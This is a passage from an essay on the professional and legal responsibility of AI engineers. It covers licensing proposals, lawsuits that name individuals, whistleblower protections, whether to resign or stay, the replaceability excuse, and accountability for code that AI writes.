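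His argument also explains why ethics codes have so little effect in court. A jury can find an engineer's conduct unreasonable even if it was ethical. But if courts judged her by the customs of her profession, a code that shaped those customs would also shape her legal duties.

### Whether to license AI engineers

Sharma (2025) would go much further than Choi and require a licence to build commercial AI products. AI engineers would train to a common standard, follow binding technical and ethical rules, and face tribunals that could end their careers. Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out for Covid-19, some of them in four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the tools were trained and tested, and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. Sharma thinks engineers with licences to lose would have refused to sell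 such tools. Licensing would also let them refuse orders to build faster, and let them share safety information with engineers at other companies.

The United States has already tried licensing software engineers on a small scale. NCEES, the council that runs the country's engineering exams, introduced a software exam in 2013. An article in *Communications of the ACM* reported that 40 states had made licensing mandatory for certain software engineers, mainly those whose systems could endanger the public. Yet only 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, and the council ended it in 2019. ACM had opposed licensing from the start. *Communications of the ACM* explained that software engineers would have to pass the general test for professional engineers, which covers subjects they don't use.

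A better exam could meet that objection, but deciding what it should test is a more serious difficulty. The Hyatt engineers could have calculated the load on a connection, but engineers have no formula for how many pairs of drug orders to try before releasing an agent. For this reason, Choi has doubted that AI work is ready for professional standards. Sharma replies that immature standards are the reason to create a profession, since its members would have to agree on some. Medicine developed in roughly that order, but early standards can be bad, and many of the people who would write them work for large companies. Licensing would also shut out capable newcomers and might push work to countries that don't require it.

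Licensing everyone who works on a model seems excessive. In construction, the engineer who seals the plans needs a licence, but not every draughtsman does. NSPE, which represents licensed engineers and so has an interest, wants the same standards to apply to people whose AI systems directly affect public safety. Such a rule could require one qualified engineer to approve a purchasing agent before it handles cancer drugs. Like the owner of a day's code changes, she would be a scapegoat unless she had the time, the information and the power to say no.

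### Who gets sued

Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2011 that about 7.4% of American doctors faced a malpractice claim each year, and 1.6% faced one that led to a payment. No similar figure seems to exist for software engineers, but claims against them personally are rare, even though the law doesn't exempt them. An employee who carelessly injures someone is usually liable along with her employer, but the injured person sues the employer because it has the money. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi points out that employers also have reason to insure their staff and defend them in court. California generally requires employers to cover losses their employees incur in doing their jobs.

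Engineers who take part in deliberate wrongdoing run a greater risk. James Liang, an engineer at Volkswagen, helped develop software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. In 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Liang knew what the software was for, so his sentence doesn't mean that engineers risk prison for honest mistakes.

Three recent lawsuits about AI name individuals, but all three concern chatbots rather than agents, and most of the people named are founders or executives.

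In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) recounts her allegation that the founders had "personally coded and designed a substantial portion" of the model. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them. The judge refused to dismiss them for the time being and let the mother gather evidence on whether the company was merely a front for the two men. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, keeping most of its terms private. Because they settled, no court decided whether writing the code had made either man liable. The argument that the company was a front would have been much harder to make against an engineer who owned no part of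 it.

Scott Winters, a pastor, is suing OpenAI in California over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to the complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in his recliner and avoid moving, and he then nearly died from blood clots in his lungs. He is also suing the chief executive, Sam Altman, and "John Doe Employees 1-10", whose names he doesn't yet know. Because these employees include engineers, this is the closest of the three cases to an ordinary engineer's position. But he accuses them of helping decide to cut safety testing short before a release in May 2024, not just of writing code.

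Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC*, seeks to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features to release and profited from the results. It names no engineers. Neither this case nor Winters's appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026.

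All three plaintiffs say the individuals made or directed important choices. If courts accept that approach, an engineer who carried out a reasonable instruction would face little legal risk, but one who helped bypass a safety test would face more.

### Whether an engineer can speak up

In January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* in freezing weather. During a break in the discussion, a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its advice, and seven astronauts died the next morning. The engineers who had objected knew the danger but couldn't stop the launch. It would be unfair to blame them as one might blame the managers, who heard the same warning and could have acted on it.

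Whistleblower laws are meant to give individual engineers more power. California's SB 53, which requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents, also forbids them to punish certain employees for speaking up or to silence them by contract. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it.

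The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes an engineer who works on a model's speed and notices a danger. It also excludes contractors, though Widder and Nafus found that some teams leave them to document a model's risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Missed chemotherapy at one hospital wouldn't meet that threshold, and the software firm isn't a frontier developer. Its engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but an agent that merges orders may be dangerous without breaking any law.

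The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would help her more. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety or health, even if no law was broken. No employment contract could take that protection away. House members introduced a matching bill, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed either.

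Contracts can silence employees even when the law would protect them, because few want to test the law. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the report. That June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to enforce such promises and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

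An internal channel is the least risky way to report a danger, so fear of retaliation is a weaker excuse for not using it than for not going to the press. But a channel works only if someone who reads the reports can stop the release. If they go to the software firm's head of sales, an engineer has done her duty by filing one, but the firm still won't act on it. How much more she must then risk depends on the danger. Missing cancer drugs would justify considerable personal risk, but a misspelt menu wouldn't require her to risk losing her home.

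### Leaving or staying

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. He called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to safety-minded staff.

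Someone who resigns stops contributing to work she thinks is wrong, and may also warn the public. Coxon's departure drew much attention to the risks of AI. A company that loses the author of its safety reports has to explain why she left. If a careful person stays, her reputation may lend credibility to decisions she would never defend.

People who favour staying point out that somebody has to test the models and object to bad releases. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that those who remain complain less. But he also saw that complaints carry more weight when the person making them might leave, so an engineer who has decided never to resign has given up some of her influence.

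An engineer's view of the danger also doesn't determine whether they should leave. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the same newsletter, though he judges current models low-risk. Someone with that view could think it urgent to leave or to stay, depending on what they can change from inside the company.

An engineer who stays to make things safer should be able to say what she has changed. She has a good argument for staying if she has delayed a release or added an approval step that a successor would have skipped, but if her objections have made no difference for two years, that argument has become an excuse. Leaving should also be judged by what it changes. A public resignation by someone with specific evidence can do a lot, while a quiet move to a rival laboratory may do nothing for safety.

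### "Somebody else would do it"

The engineer at the software firm might say that refusing to hide the fault would have been pointless, because a colleague would have hidden it instead. She would have lost her job, and the patients would still have missed their treatment. This excuse depends on the idea that people are responsible only for outcomes that would have been different without them.

An engineer can be responsible for a result that would have happened without her. If two people each put a fatal dose of poison in a man's tea, both are murderers, even though he would have died if only one of them had done it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a related case in 1969, in which a man decides on his own to do something, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. The man seems responsible, although he would have done it either way. The engineer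 has an even weaker excuse than he does, because she could have refused, even if the result would have been the same.

Usually she can't be sure that a colleague would hide the fault if she refused. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance of that, and that hiding it causes £100,000 of harm on average. Refusing still prevents £10,000 of harm on average, because there is a 10% chance that the colleague would speak up or ask for another week of tests. And if "someone else would do it anyway" were a valid excuse, everyone on a team of forty could use it, and nobody would be responsible for something that all of them could have stopped.

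An engineer's replaceability matters more when she is deciding whether to take a job at all. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. The consequences alone suggest that George should accept, but Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing work he believes is wrong. An engineer can reasonably give weight to both. If she joins a laboratory to slow it down, who would otherwise have taken the job is relevant to whether joining was wise, but she is still accountable for what she does there.

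Engineers are much harder to replace together than one at a time. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. Both cases show that staff have some power, though not that they will use it for safety. A licence would work in a similar way, because every possible replacement would have the same duty to refuse.

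### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and engineers there increasingly give instructions and review the results. If a coding agent wrote the rule that merges two drug orders, the engineer can truthfully say that she did not write it.

That would be no defence for a licensed engineer. Under NSPE's account, an engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them, and has no part in the design, is not in responsible charge. In software, responsible charge would mean deciding what the agent must never do, choosing the tests and being able to explain the result, even if a machine wrote every line. An engineer who knowingly approves a change she doesn't understand has made her own choice, unless her employer gave her only two minutes to review each change.

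AI also weakens engineers' power to refuse work. When a company needs fewer people to build a product, a resignation disrupts it less, and a manager can give a coding agent the task that an engineer turned down. The agent may also refuse some requests, but its developer trained it to do so and can train it differently. Fewer people also see what is in the product, so fewer could report a fault. The engineers who remain will each oversee more of the system than anyone did before, so they will be responsible for more, and it will be more important that they can stop a release.
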